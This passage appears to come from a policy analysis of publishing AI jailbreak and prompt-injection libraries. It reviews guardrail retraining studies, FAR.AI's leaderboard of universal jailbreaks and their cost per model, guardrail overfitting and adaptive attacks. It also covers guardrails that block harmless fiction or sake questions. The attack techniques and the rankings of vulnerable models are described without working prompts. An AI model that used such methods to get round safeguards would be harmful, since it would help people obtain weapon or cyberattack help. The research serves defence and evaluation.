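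Microsoft disclosed and patched the flaws in early March, when Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using them. A week later, a security researcher used the patches to work out an exploit and uploaded it to GitHub. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) reports that Microsoft's security team removed the exploit six hours later. Many researchers were angry, partly because Microsoft had a commercial interest in the flawed product and owned GitHub. The code was still available elsewhere, and GitHub later allowed people to upload it again.

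The removal could have protected companies that hadn't yet installed the patches. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that it mainly hurt defenders, who couldn't study the exploit while mass attacks continued. People had six hours to copy the exploit, so the removal probably delayed few determined attackers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), by contrast, treats credible evidence of active exploitation as one of the grounds for disclosing a flaw in another organisation's software.

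In April, GitHub's *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) proposed new rules that would distinguish "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" in support of research. In June, GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version, which explicitly permits exploit code that has both defensive and offensive uses. GitHub assumes that such projects have good intentions. It can still intervene, subject to appeal, when someone uses the site to directly support an unlawful attack that causes technical harm, for example by delivering malware from a GitHub page.

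GitHub's permission for research clearly covers an AI attack library. Its exception for technical harm covers AI attacks less well, because GitHub defines such harm as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. A prompt injection that deletes a company's files would qualify, but a jailbreak that helps someone write fraudulent emails probably wouldn't, even if many people lost money. GitHub would need to rely on its other rules in that case. It could also face the same conflict of interest again if someone posted a damaging jailbreak for one of Microsoft's own AI products.

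### Software patches and model fixes

Mozilla's *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* presents 0DIN as the next step after the bug bounty that Netscape started for its browser in the mid-1990s. This comparison with software works for finding and reporting flaws, but less well for what happens after a fix.

| | Software that customers install | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
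|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the fix | Each customer | The developer | Each user who switches to a new version |
| What the fix does | Usually closes a specific flaw | Lowers the attack's success rate | May lower it, in the new version only |
| Vulnerable copies | Remain until customers update | Disappear if the developer retires the old version | Remain indefinitely |

The worst problem in the software record is that customers leave known flaws unpatched for months, and hosted models avoid it. Kenna praised Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, for waiting 30 more days before publishing full details so that customers could install patches. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model does not need to give customers that time once the developer has deployed a fix, although the same jailbreak may still work on other companies' models.

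A correct software patch stops an exploit every time, but a classifier or further training only makes a jailbreak less likely to work. Suppose a fix blocks 99% of attempts, and an attacker tries 100 variations with independent chances of success. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer can reduce this risk by suspending accounts that make repeated attempts, but an attacker can open more. Publishing a jailbreak after a fix can therefore still help attackers by giving them a starting point for variations.

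Open-weight models resemble unpatched software, except that the people at risk can't protect themselves by updating anything. An attack on a mail server works only if the victim still runs the vulnerable version, so every update removes a potential target. But someone who wants dangerous instructions can choose which model to jailbreak and keep an old copy. That person may not need a published jailbreak, however, because anyone with the weights and some skill can train the safeguards away.

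Prompt injections are more like ordinary software exploits than jailbreaks are, because the victim runs the vulnerable system. If a hospital's AI assistant reads a malicious email and leaks patient records, the hospital can switch models, filter incoming text or stop the assistant from sending data out. The software studies are therefore a better guide to publishing prompt injections than to publishing jailbreaks. They support giving the hospital time to act before a working attack becomes public.

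Developers could collect better evidence on jailbreaks of their hosted models than researchers had on software exploits. Bilge and Dumitras had data only from computers with Symantec's software, but a developer can see every request to its own model. It could count attempts to use a particular jailbreak before and after it appeared in a public library, and compare them with attempts to use similar jailbreaks that remained private. The developer could publish the totals without revealing anything useful to attackers.

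## Whether developers use public attacks to fix their models

Developers can use new jailbreaks in public libraries to build defences, and research since 2024 has made this much quicker. Companies don't necessarily do this, and tests of four leading models in July 2026 found very large differences between them.

### From a published attack to a defence

Suppose a library publishes a new role-play jailbreak. A developer's engineers first run it against their current model. If it works, they have a language model write hundreds of variants that keep the role-play but change the characters, wording and harmful request. They then train a guardrail model on the variants, or train the main model to refuse them. The training data also needs harmless role-play, or the guardrail may learn to block anyone who writes fiction. Before deployment, the engineers measure how many attacks still get through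 and how many harmless requests the guardrail blocks.

The claim that a few examples are enough to block a whole class of attacks comes from *Rapid Response*, by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024). They gave each defence one successful example of each of six known attack strategies. A language model then attempted 1,000 imitations per strategy, and the team used these to train an existing guardrail model, Llama Guard 2. They placed it in front of three language models, including GPT-4o, to test it.

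The guardrail cut the success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of unfamiliar variants, such as a strategy that hid the request in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. If half of all attacks had worked before, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3% of the unfamiliar ones would have worked afterwards.

Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Across both test sets, 12% of attacks succeeded when the team trained the guardrail on the single examples alone, compared with 1.3% when the team trained it with the full set of imitations. A simpler defence, which filtered prompts by text patterns, also did well on familiar attacks but much worse on unfamiliar ones. A developer that only blocks the published wording would probably get a similar result.

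The guardrail refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But Peng and colleagues took the harmless training examples and the harmless test requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the guardrail might wrongly block more requests in a product with different users. They also wrote the unfamiliar variants themselves and did not give attackers a chance to adapt to the new guardrail.

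Their method assumes that a developer can notice a jailbreak and respond before it does serious harm. That assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak that produces spam, but less so for one that could reveal a weapon design in a single conversation.

The study took its attack code from an open toolkit, its harmful requests from AdvBench and its judge from JailbreakBench. Without these public resources, the team would have had to build all three first.

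### A guardrail that updates itself

Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, uses a similar method in a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how its guardrail learns from attacks it has missed. Sangfor's security staff look for new jailbreak techniques in customer reports, internal tests, preprints and security forums. When they confirm that one gets past the guardrail, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software does the rest:

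1. Language models work out the rules of the technique and apply them to harmful and harmless requests from Sangfor's own stock, which produces about 4,000 training samples.
2. A checking stage sends back mislabelled samples. It keeps every sample that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones.
3. The system trains a new guardrail on the samples kept from every round so far. It deploys the new version only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one. The score falls both for missed attacks and for wrongly blocked requests.

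A round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the language models generated poor samples in that language.

The threats included new kinds of harmful content as well as jailbreaks. Ming and colleagues give detailed error rates for one of each.

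| Threat | Guardrail | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | March 2026 version | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | After the update | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | March 2026 version | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | After the update | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The old guardrail already caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but it also blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. The update barely improved security, but it made the guardrail usable for people who write fiction, an improvement that the attack success rate does not measure.

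Sangfor's figures come from its own product and mostly from its own customers' traffic. But the final guardrail also scored 92 to 97 on three sets of attacks that the team reproduced from published papers, compared with 71 to 82 for the March version. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time an attack circulates before Sangfor's staff notice it, which could be much longer. The system also handles only single exchanges, not attacks spread over a long conversation.

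Full automation has proved harder. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when an input looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard scored above 92 on all three new jailbreak techniques but only 19 on false claims about territorial sovereignty, because those claims looked like ordinary text and so never triggered retraining.

Sangfor keeps a human check at the start of each round, partly to make the system hard to poison. This is a good precaution for anyone training directly on a public library, because without a check, a contributor could submit harmless prompts labelled as attacks and teach the guardrail to block them.

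Google has used public jailbreaks for testing instead of training. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. (In garak, "probes" are packaged tests.) Because real attacks are rare, they gave wrongly flagged everyday requests ten times the weight of missed attacks when setting the threshold for flagging a request. Their chosen classifier missed 2.4% of harmful requests disguised with public jailbreaks, although they had not trained it on any such requests. The work informed classifiers that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

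### Four models against the same public techniques

These projects show that developers can turn known attacks into defences. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, tested how well the leading developers have done this. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack components, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three were ways to present a harmful request, such as a fictional document with a gap to fill in. The other 44 were additions, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message.

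The components fit together in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. They ran these against four models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

To save money, the team dropped weak combinations early. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 new ones. The team then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain and counted any that succeeded on at least 54 (75%) as universal jailbreaks.

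| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The attacks clearly led Grok and Gemini to answer requests they otherwise refused. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack, Grok answered 15 of them at least once, and no other model answered more than one.

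A reply counted as a success only if three automated judges found it compliant, relevant and detailed enough. On 600 replies that staff had labelled, the judges missed 24% of real successes but wrongly passed only 2% of failures, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so some might have been useless to an attacker.

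The $58 is an average per jailbreak, because FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on the random search against Grok and found 63 jailbreaks. For an attacker who wants just one jailbreak in a chosen domain other than biology, Timm and colleagues estimate $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. All these figures cover only the fees for using the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which took a team of specialists to build.

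The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. Finding no successes in 1,000 attempts doesn't prove that success is impossible, so the calculation allows for about three that the team could have missed by chance. A larger search that also found none would have given a higher figure. Even so, the gap between the models is real. By the same method, the cheapest domain for Grok costs $102, about 140 times less than the limit for the two strongest models.

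FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates one result by describing a $58 attack on Grok as working "across every domain we tested". The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

### Why some developers leave known weaknesses open

All four companies could read the same papers and forums, but only two had models that resisted the attacks. Publishing an attack therefore doesn't guarantee that developers will defend against it. The leaderboard also doesn't show that public libraries made Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resistant, because Anthropic and OpenAI also learn from their own testers and private bounties and might have built the same defences if nobody had published anything.

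The biology results suggest that Google and SpaceXAI could have done better. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains. Filters rejected nearly all the plain biology requests before they reached Gemini, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks. Oddly, the filters blocked no cyberattack requests even though Google had already deployed classifiers for them. Google may use those classifiers only in its own apps, whereas FAR.AI tested Gemini through the developer interface.

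In an interview summarised in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave gave several reasons for the difference. Companies started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and good safeguards take about a year to develop. Safe and dangerous requests are also easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has industrial uses.

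Developers also differ in how they prioritize fixing jailbreaks. Gleave said that one developer answered a report of a severe universal jailbreak with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of finding as its top priority. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has defended its approach by saying that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which they dispute.

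FAR.AI calls the weaknesses fixable because the defences are public and other companies already use them. This is convincing as far as engineering goes, since two models withstood all 1,500 combinations. But strong safeguards can also flag harmless requests, which the leaderboard doesn't measure. Gleave said Fable 5 treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed it to a weaker model. A company that sells coding tools can't be that cautious about cyber requests, because malicious code often resembles ordinary system software.

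To pressure slower developers, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get practical help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks, so adaptive attacks could still work on a model that meets it. FAR.AI can't force anyone to comply, but it suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Buyers should also ask how often a model refuses harmless requests.

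Newer results from the testing company Gray Swan, which keeps its test items private, suggest that a gap remains. In November, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure something different from FAR.AI's, so they can't show whether Google fixed the weaknesses found in July.

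### What public components save an attacker

FAR.AI's results also support the case against publication. Its announcement says a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Against Grok, roughly one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, so someone with FAR.AI's software would have needed almost no skill. Without public components, that person would have had to invent the techniques or find someone who knew them.

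FAR.AI didn't test attackers who had to start from nothing, so it is unknown how much time this saves. The saving may be small for many of the techniques. Gleave compares some of the most effective ones, such as false claims of authority, to "social engineering a rather credulous individual", and people can think of those without a library. Skill also still matters, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones.

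The saving depends even more on the developer. The public components produced nothing against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By contrast, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model. Publishing attacks therefore helps attackers most against developers that have done the least to fix their models in response.

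Attackers can use the leaderboard to choose which models to try first, but they could learn the same thing by testing four models in an afternoon. Buyers and regulators have few other ways to compare safeguards. FAR.AI left the details of working jailbreaks out of the public report. It sent the full version to the leading developers before publication and offers it to governments and established researchers on request.

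### The L1B3RT4S test

Pliny's L1B3RT4S collection would be a good place to look for signs that developers fix public attacks, because its prompts name the companies they target. The research project Failure First (F41LUR3-F1R57) extracted 149 prompts from it and tested a random 30 on each of DeepSeek v3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super. By its count, DeepSeek answered 73% of the prompts at least partially and 30% fully, while Nemotron answered 63% at least partially and 50% fully.

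The results are weak evidence of whether the jailbreaks worked. Every prompt asked how to pick a lock, which many models will explain without a jailbreak, and Failure First doesn't report how the two models answered without one. If DeepSeek normally explains lock-picking nine times out of ten, the jailbreaks made it less helpful. With only 30 prompts per model, chance could also move each percentage by about 16 points in either direction. A language model graded the replies, and Failure First doesn't report checking those grades against human ones.

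A baseline of plain requests would have fixed the worst of these problems. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests and up to 99.4% of the same kind of request under attack. Requests that the model would have answered anyway can't explain that difference.

Failure First asks why such well-known techniques still work, but its test can't establish that they do. It also didn't compare models from before and after Pliny published the prompts, which would be needed to tell whether any developer had responded.

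### Whether publication has caused a fix

Some evidence suggests that developers respond to published attacks, but it is mostly indirect. OpenAI appears to have patched some JailbreakBench prompts, but it was updating its models anyway and may have known about the attack from elsewhere. Timm and colleagues adapted public prompts instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched widely shared ones. They are experienced testers, but they didn't measure this. If they are right, publication leads to fixes, but often only for the exact wording.

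Makers of guardrails provide more direct evidence. Sangfor's staff read preprints and security forums to find new techniques, although Ming and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 threats came from those sources. *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails*, by the security company F5, reports that the company's automated research agents found a November 2025 paper on attacks written as poems and extracted the attack pattern within days. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and extracting a pattern is only the start of a fix, but it does show publication prompting defensive work. These companies sell protection against new attacks, so they have a commercial reason to look for them.

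DeepSeek is the clearest counterexample, because a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of its V4-Pro model still worked on V4-Pro, word for word. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI also reports that low-skill attacks on V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested.

Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak after a private report and intense government pressure. A developer that wants to fix an attack doesn't need it to be public, and publication may not persuade a developer that doesn't care. Publication probably matters most for companies that would ignore a private report but respond to a public one, and for smaller firms and guardrail makers that nobody thinks to notify.

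A library could test this directly with mild attacks that it already plans to release. Its maintainers could publish a random half now, hold back the rest for three months, and run both halves against the same hosted models every week. If the published half stopped working sooner, publication would be the likely cause. The maintainers could also try reworded versions of each attack to see whether developers had fixed the weakness or only blocked the original wording.

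## Whether developers overfit to known attacks

When a published attack stops working, the developer may have made a general fix or may have overfitted to that attack. To find out which, researchers have to try attacks that the developer hasn't seen, and their results depend heavily on how they choose those attacks.

### Three ways to overfit

If a developer trains a guardrail model on all 40 wordings of the role-play request in the marmalade probe, the model may simply memorise them. It would then block those 40 wordings but miss a new one.

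A defense trained on known attacks may learn a surface pattern, such as the phrase "fictional character". It would then catch new wordings that contain the phrase but miss role-play attacks that don't use it.

A developer can also overfit without training on the test, by building several guardrails and keeping the one with the best public score. Suppose ten guardrails would each catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and the public test has 50 prompts. If their errors are independent, the highest score among the ten will be about 88% on average, although the guardrail that earned it is no better than the other nine. This inflation shrinks as the test gets larger.

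Researchers can measure the combined effect of all three as a generalisation gap:

G = A_public − A_new

A_public is a guardrail's accuracy on public prompts (the share it classifies correctly), and A_new is its accuracy on new ones. A guardrail that gets 90% of public prompts right and 60% of new ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. Overfitting may not be the cause of the gap, since the new prompts may just be harder.

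### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections, including JailbreakBench and a set of jailbreaks shared online in 2022 and 2023. Young created the other 145 for the study. The table gives the results for six of the ten guardrails.

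| Guardrail | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Gap in points | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 97.3% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 64.1% |
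| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 65.7% |

Qwen3Guard had the best public score and the largest gap. Young thinks it may have overfitted to public benchmarks, possibly because its training data included them.

The new set is small, so chance matters. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 27% to 42%. The 95% margin of error on a gap is roughly

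1.96 × √(A_public(1 − A_public)/1300 + A_new(1 − A_new)/145)

For Qwen3Guard this comes to about 8 points, far too little to explain a gap of 57. For the smaller Granite model it is 8.6 points, more than the 6.5-point gap, so that model may have no real gap. The actual margins are probably wider, because the formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Of the 145 prompts, 75 use one of two styles of attack, presenting the request as research or as company business, and a guardrail that misses one prompt in a style is likely to miss others.

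### How the new prompts differ

About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that approved every prompt, having learned nothing from either set, would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a gap of more than 31 points.

Young's totals allow an estimate of the gap on harmful prompts alone. For LlamaGuard-3-8B, the gap shrinks from 26 points to about three at most. This guardrail misses most attacks, whether public or new, and its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard still has a gap of between 53 and 62 points, so the mix of prompts can't explain its result.

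The harmful prompts also differ in kind. One public example bluntly asks for a script that hijacks someone's computer to mine cryptocurrency. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks about the process for getting into the vendor database. That could be the start of a fraud or an ordinary question from a confused contractor. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with one another, but a guardrail with no other information about the user could reasonably let this one through. Young also acknowledges a possible bias towards attack styles that seemed likely to succeed.

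The results within the public set suggest that difficulty matters a lot. Across all ten guardrails, the error rate on JailbreakBench requests was between 9% and 28%, depending on the category, but it was 57% on the jailbreaks shared online, which had been public for at least as long. If publishing an attack were enough for developers to train their guardrails against it, the guardrails should have done well on both.

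Young's study is therefore good evidence that a guardrail's public score can be a poor guide to how it handles a new style of attack. It is much weaker evidence that the developers trained on the public prompts, and Young accepts that the results can't prove this. A company choosing a guardrail may not care why Qwen3Guard missed most of the new attacks, but the reason matters more to whoever has to improve it. The developer needs to clean up the training data if the guardrail memorised the prompts, but needs to add more varied examples if it never learned to recognise a fraudulent business request.

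Young proposes ranking guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, but an inaccurate guardrail can also have a small gap between its results on known and new prompts. One that flipped a coin would have no gap. The two models with the smallest gaps mishandled more than a third of harmless prompts, and a guardrail that flags almost anything will do well on a set in which 135 of 145 prompts are harmful. In 11% of its responses, the smaller Granite model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained harmful material. Buyers would learn more from seeing accuracy on new attacks alongside the share of harmless requests blocked.

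### The claim that a detector memorised its test

Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report a more dramatic collapse. They built a small attack detector and compared it with several others, including one called protectai-v2. They scored each detector with F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks the detector catches, FP is the number of harmless prompts it flags, and FN is the number of attacks it misses. The best possible score is 1.

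The detector protectai-v2 scored 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the team, but 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public attacks and could not recognise ones published after its release.

The second test can't support that conclusion, because it probably contained no jailbreaks. The team used JBB-Behaviors, the benchmark's list of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, rather than its archive of working attacks. Young, who used harmful requests from the same benchmark, describes them as direct requests with no framing, so they are payloads without a technique. A detector that looks for attack techniques should find nothing in a blunt request for malware, which the main model's own safeguards should refuse. On this list, protectai-v2 flagged about 1% of the harmless requests and none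 of the harmful ones. It would have done the same whether it had memorised known jailbreaks or learned to recognise jailbreaks properly.

The paper also wrongly presents the figure of 0.000 as the best F1 the detector could reach at any threshold (the score above which a prompt counts as an attack). With the threshold at its lowest, the detector would flag all 200 prompts, catching 100 harmful requests and raising 100 false alarms, for an F1 of 200/300, or 0.667. The reported zero must come from a fixed threshold. Neves and colleagues' own detector scored 0.714 on this list, only slightly better than flagging everything, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless requests.

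GuardNet itself is a clearer case of overfitting in the paper. The team scored at least eight versions of its detector on the same 50 prompts. For the final version, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set, but they describe their scores on the 50 prompts as the best from a sweep of thresholds, which is overfitting by selection. The detector's F1 on JBB-Behaviors was about 0.2 lower, though the switch from attacks to plain requests could explain much of the drop.

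### Attackers who adapt

Adaptive attacks are a harder test of a defence than new static attacks. Researchers have repeatedly found that defences with excellent results on static tests do much worse against an adaptive attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive attack against each of seven existing prompt injection defences. The tests used AI agents doing simulated office, banking and travel tasks. On one small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the average was 11.5 points higher for the adaptive attacks.

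Adaptation may account for less of the rise than these figures suggest. To save money, the team ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40, which it calls a "vulnerable subset". If the static attacks would have succeeded on 35% of those 40 cases, for example, adaptation would have added only about seven points on the Qwen model. The team could show how much adaptation added by reporting the static results for the same 40 cases.

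He and colleagues blame the weakness of trained defences on narrow training data. An automated attacker tends to find one trick that works and repeat it, so a defence may learn very little from a thousand generated attacks. They therefore rewarded their own attacker for variety, and trained the agent to check that each action served the user's original task. Each of six adaptive attacks then succeeded in at most three of 40 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 20%. Even so, their defence did far better than the others on the same kind of test.

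*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) reports more mixed results. Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it would treat the plain one. The output-level version trains the model to reproduce the reasoning and reply it originally gave to the plain request. The activation-level version trains the model to have the same internal state for both requests just before it starts to respond. Each model trained on only about 100 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests for the jailbreak defence, and 500 pairs for the injection defence, plus some harmless examples.

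The researchers then trained a separate language model to attack each defended model. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 40 jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the share of tasks that at least one of eight prompt injections hijacked.

| Model | Jailbreaks, no defence | Jailbreaks, activation-level training | Injections, no defence | Injections, activation-level training |
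|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0% | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 0% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 14% | 100% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 33% | 100% | 96% |

Overfitting to known attacks is not inevitable. On three of the five models, activation-level training stopped nearly every jailbreak from an attacker that had almost always succeeded without it. The trained models also refused at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced their reasoning with arguments for complying, a kind of interference their training had not included.

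The injection results suggest that static tests can understate a model's vulnerability. On Gemma, static injections succeeded no more than 3.5% of the time after activation-level training, but the adaptive attacker hijacked 96% of tasks. Part of the difference arises because the adaptive figure counts a task as hijacked if any of eight attempts succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 3.5% chance, at least one of the eight would succeed about 25% of the time (1 − 0.965⁸), so most of the rise would still come from adaptation.

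A developer who relied on static scores for GPT-OSS-20B would have chosen the wrong defence. Output-level training beat activation-level training on all three static injection tests. In one of them, attacks succeeded 4% of the time against output-level training and 30% of the time against activation-level training. Under adaptive attack, however, the output-level defence failed on 57% of tasks and the activation-level defence on 37%.

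The jailbreak defence may have faced an easier test than the injection defence. Its training pairs came from PAIR, a method in which one language model writes and revises jailbreaks against another, and the adaptive jailbreaker started from examples in the same style. The injection attacker started from 16 hand-written patterns, several of them unlike the simple injections in the training data. A jailbreaker that started from different examples might have done better. Activation-level training against jailbreaks also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by about 3 to 8 points, which is a large loss for a company that sells its model on general ability.

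### Practice prompts and official prompts

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, uses a held-out set in its AILuminate safety benchmark. Developers get a practice set of prompts, and MLCommons grades their models on an official set that it keeps private. According to MLCommons, each set has 12,000 prompts per language.

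Two parallel sets avoid Young's main problem. If the practice and official prompts come from the same process, the two sets should be about equally hard, so a model that does far better on the practice set has probably memorised parts of it. But the comparison can't detect whether a model has learned the surface patterns of the practice prompts, because the official prompts share those patterns and the model will do well on both.

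For jailbreaks, Goel and colleagues define a "resilience gap":

R = S_plain − S_attacked

Across 39 open-weight models, an average of 79.9% of replies to ordinary harmful prompts were safe. After a program applied jailbreak techniques to the same prompts, the average fell to 60.1%. The difference, about 20 points, is the resilience gap.

The resilience gap compares replies with and without an attack, while the generalisation gap compares public attacks with new ones. A developer that trained on every technique in the benchmark could reduce its resilience gap to nearly zero and still have a large generalisation gap.

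Errors by the automated judge may account for some of the 20-point gap. Goel and colleagues tested the judge on labelled examples that they had altered with the attack techniques. It marked 17% of unsafe replies as safe and 30% of safe replies as unsafe. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe model would score only 70%. The average score without attacks was nearly 80%, so the judge must have made fewer mistakes on ordinary replies, unless the labelled examples were unusually hard. If the judge wrongly marks more safe replies as unsafe when an attack is present, the gap will look larger than it is. The team considers the judge's accuracy too low for a full release.

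The benchmark was a draft, version 0.5. Its results page, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, identifies the models only by number, so a buyer can't use it to compare products. The draft also took its underlying prompts from the practice set, which developers could have trained on. Goel and colleagues planned to use hidden prompts in version 1.0.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that combines four public evaluations with the organisation's own unpublished adversarial test. If a developer tuned its model to the public evaluations, the combined score could rise while resistance to attack stayed the same, so the separate results are more informative than the total.

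### What secrecy costs

A held-out attack doesn't stay secret for long once testers use it on a hosted model, because the developer receives every prompt and can log it, study it and train on it. An agreement not to keep test traffic helps, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer follows it. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where its developer doesn't see the prompts.

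Disclosure creates a more awkward conflict, because a tester can't give a developer everything it needs to fix a weakness and still use the same attack as a fair test. Goel and colleagues kept their attacks secret and even withheld the names of the papers that described them, because naming those papers could compromise the benchmark. But they also followed the norms of coordinated disclosure, so they were privately describing the attacks to the owners of the systems they had tested. Those owners can now fix the weaknesses, but they can also tune their models to the attacks, which then no longer work as a held-out test.

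Gray Swan finds new attacks for its private benchmarks through public competitions, which give it a steady supply. But the competitors know their own attacks and can publish or reuse them. Withholding attacks, as Gray Swan and FAR.AI both do, also makes the open library less useful, because smaller developers can't use the withheld attacks to find weaknesses in their own models.

Held-out tests therefore work best alongside a public library. Developers can use the library's attacks to find and fix weaknesses, and the private tests then check whether the fixes generalise. Both need funding, and the owner of the private tests gets no outside contributors.

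### Marker strings, licences and rotation

Benchmark designers sometimes put a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in every file of a dataset. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it was almost certainly trained on the files.

Markers take almost no effort to add, but they are easy to lose. Someone who copies a prompt into a forum post or a new dataset will usually leave out the code, and a paraphrase won't contain it. A tester also can't ask a guardrail model to complete the code if the model returns only a label. Markers make sense only for test items, because marking a whole attack library would discourage developers from the training that the library is supposed to support.

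A licence can ban training on test items even after a marker has gone, although a breach is hard to detect. Some evidence suggests that licences influence careful developers. When Neves and colleagues audited the licences on GuardNet's training data, they found that some sources lacked permissive licences and retrained the detector without those sources. Its F1 fell by about 0.16, and further training on the remaining data recovered little of the loss. However, the final system includes an earlier component trained on data that contained BeaverTails, the dataset whose licence bars commercial use. Unless the team retrained that component, the audit didn't keep all the restricted data out.

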